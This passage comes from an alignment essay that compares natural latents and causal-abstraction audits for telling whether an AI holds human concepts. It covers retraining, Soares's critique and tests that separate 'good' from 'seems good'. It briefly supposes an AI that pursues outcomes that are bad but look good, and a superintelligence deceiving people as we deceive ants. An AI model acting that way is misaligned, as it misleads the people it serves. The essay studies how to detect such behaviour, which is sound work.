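Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories, accounts of a network that have no connection to its internal workings. A theorem about convergence doesn't prevent these, since a network can contain a concept without using it, as network A did with hot-or-cold. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but that isn't evidence that the pond represents the word.

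Passing a test designed for people isn't enough to show that a network solves it the way people do. In 2023, Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories in which a character has a false belief. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that should not have affected the reasoning, and the models did significantly worse. Psychologists can infer a child's understanding from the original stories because they have some idea of how children solve them, but a language model might solve them by drawing on similar stories in its training data. Newer models may handle the altered stories well, but a higher score alone would not show how they do it.

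This argument seems right for anyone who has to rely on one particular network. If an AI system advises people about what others know or believe, its operators need to know that its answers depend on something that plays the role of a belief. Interventions can provide evidence of this, unlike agreement between the AI's predictions and people's.

### "Good" and "seems good"

The theorem identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling. One critic pointed out that this causes trouble for values. Suppose that "good" is natural and that "seems good but is actually bad" is natural too. An AI may have a single latent that combines them and sorts outcomes into three kinds:

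| Outcome | Is it good? | Does it seem good? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes |
| Bad and looks bad | No | No |
| Bad but looks good | No | Yes |

The latent determines the answers to both questions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An engineer who wants the AI to pursue what is good would have to use examples to pick out that concept. But if people label the examples by how they look, their labels will fit "seems good" perfectly. The critic suspected that this problem would be easy to solve for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

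Causal abstraction can help show whether a network acts on "good" or "seems good", but only if the tests include outcomes that are bad but look good. For outcomes that are as good or bad as they look, a high-level model based on "good" and one based on "seems good" make the same predictions, even after an interchange intervention. The researcher also has to label the deceptive outcomes correctly, and the most important cases are the hardest to label.

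A related problem is that when the observables are appearances, redundancy favours "seems good". Suppose the observables are a person's face and voice, and that one in ten people who look and sound happy is pretending, which neither the face nor the voice reveals. Within this group, whether a person is really happy has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and each redundancy error is also 0.47 bits. Even if the AI's latent mediates exactly, the bound on the uncertainty about real happiness that remains given that latent is 0.94 bits. This is twice the original uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing about real happiness. Seeming happy easily passes the redundancy test over the whole population, because either the face or the voice is enough to work out whether someone seems happy.

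Better observables sometimes solve this. For example, people's behavior over the following month may reveal whether they were pretending. But *The Pointers Problem* gives examples of facts that a person can't determine from their observations even in principle, such as whether someone they will never encounter is happy. If no two parts of the world each nearly determine whether a concept applies, the concept can't pass the test, however much people care about it.

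Wentworth is more optimistic. In a reply to a reader, he gave a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions and that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. He was less sure whether "human values" are a natural abstraction in their own right, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures.

The existing examples don't settle the question. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs, trees and biased coins but very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness.

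One commenter on the post suggested honesty as a further difficult case. Ant traps deceive ants into carrying poison home, but we wouldn't normally call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might regard people the way we regard ants. Another replied that the meaning of "honesty", like that of "pest" or "contamination", includes a judgement about what is good or bad. A third doubted whether "chair" is natural, since chairs vary so much that they may have nothing in common except being suitable for one person to sit on.

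Concepts like these might still be natural over a part of the world that includes people. An alien would probably never think of the shape of the human body on its own, but would need the concept after meeting humans. Similarly, an AI that never sits needs something like "chair" to predict where people will sit. This reply is less convincing for honesty, because people disagree about which acts count as honest. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as a low-level tool. According to the paper, everyday concepts are probably more complicated structures that involve several latents, each natural under different conditions. The theory of those structures is unfinished.

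### What happens after retraining

A causal abstraction result applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer applies once engineers retrain the network. A researcher can test the old mapping on the new weights, which takes much less computation than searching for a new one. If the mapping passes, that is evidence that the network still encodes the concept in the same way. If it fails, the network may have lost the concept or may just encode it differently. Unchanged answers don't show that the old result still holds, because even one step of training can change how well a high-level model fits the network.

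The guarantee from natural latents still holds after retraining as long as the new network meets the theorem's conditions, even if it encodes the concept differently. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* worried that AIs can learn from data that people can't learn much from. The reply was that two agents can use different sources and disagree about other parts of the world, as long as they agree about the parts in question. However, people usually retrain a network to change its predictions, and approximate agreement may not be enough.

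### Doubts about the research programme

When asked about the path to AI safety applications, Wentworth said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He plans to work out the core of a theory of agency first and then put it into practice. One likely obstacle to direct application is the mismatch between predicting text and predicting the physical world. His warning weakens the case for convergence in today's AI systems, and nobody can yet show that a chatbot has a human concept just by citing the theorem.

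Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, shares Wentworth's hopes but has criticised his mathematics. He explains the hope with the example of predicting the velocity of one gas particle after a long time. Unless someone can simulate every particle almost perfectly, the best they can do is use a probability distribution that depends on the average energy. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both need something equivalent to energy. He hopes that concepts like "tree" and "window" are similar, though less precise.

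Soares reviewed Wentworth's work before the 2025 paper on natural latents appeared. He objected that one of the theorems held only for infinitely many variables and implied nothing about finite collections of things, such as windows. Another theorem assumed that a small summary of the data exists, which he thought came close to assuming the conclusion. He wanted an explanation of why such summaries are so common. He also felt that Wentworth had oversold his results.

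Wentworth agreed that the existence of summaries was a big gap in his theorems, and later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it was to extend his results to finite cases. Another researcher defended him, saying Wentworth had always described the mathematics to him as tentative.

The 2025 theorem deals with the objection about infinity, since it applies to as few as two observables and has explicit error bounds. The other objection remains, because Wentworth and Lorell can now say when a natural latent exists and what follows if it does, but not why the world should contain one for windows or friendship. Soares guessed that natural abstractions become very numerous once the definition is loose enough to include windows, and he expected the ones a mind pays attention to would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. If he is right, living in the same world as people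 would not be enough to give an AI the concepts they use, and researchers would have to examine each system to find out which concepts it uses.

### Choosing a test for the purpose

Natural latents are a better guide to communication than causal abstraction. A person and an AI can start with parts of the world that both predict well, and with concepts that leave traces in many places, such as trees or temperature. They can check whether they agree by comparing the probabilities they assign to new cases. They still have to work out which words go with which latents, but conversation gives them plenty of examples.

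One of Wentworth and Lorell's readers proposed a more ambitious use, in which an AI gathers information about things the person hasn't seen. If the AI's latent mediates and the person's concept is redundant, the person could in principle work out the concept's value from the AI's latent alone. This would be very useful, but what the AI learns could undermine the agreement the method depends on.

Auditing one AI model calls for causal abstraction. Gaps on the human side matter least here, because the auditor only has to understand the high-level model well enough to say what value each variable should have on each input. The high-level model doesn't have to describe how people think. It helps to write down rival high-level models, such as one that uses "good" and one that uses "seems good", and to choose inputs for which their predictions differ.

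A high-level model may also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to separate the two kinds of input. The researcher uses distributed alignment search to locate a variable in the network, then swaps its value between pairs of inputs. Two inputs are linked if the swap works in both directions. The researcher then searches for groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.

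Toy network B shows why this is useful. Treating its OR unit as the first particle's direction gave an interchange intervention accuracy of only 56%. But whenever the second particle is moving left, the OR unit exactly copies the first particle's direction, so every swap among those inputs works. Reporting that condition would be much more informative than reporting the average.

Specifying values requires both kinds of evidence. The concepts people care about must have counterparts in the AI's model, and natural latents can help establish this for some of them. The observables have to be rich enough to distinguish what is good from what only seems good. Interventions must then show that the AI's decisions depend on the right concept. No one has done all of this for any concept as difficult as goodness or friendship. Even if someone did, it would only identify what people care about and would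 not determine how much weight to give each thing when they conflict.

Natural latents are best suited to carrying a concept over to a successor model, because people can check their own concept before the successor exists. Once engineers have trained the successor, they should compare its predictions with people's, especially for any rare events on which the concept depends. A successor that predicts the details better than people do may still agree with them about coarser observables, such as a town's average temperature rather than the temperature in each street. A latent that mediates between the detailed observables also mediates between the coarser ones, so the theorem still applies to any concept that is redundant across the coarser ones. If it also matters that the successor acts on the concept, the engineers will have to repeat the interventions on the new network. They should keep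 the high-level model and the test inputs, but expect to search for a new mapping.
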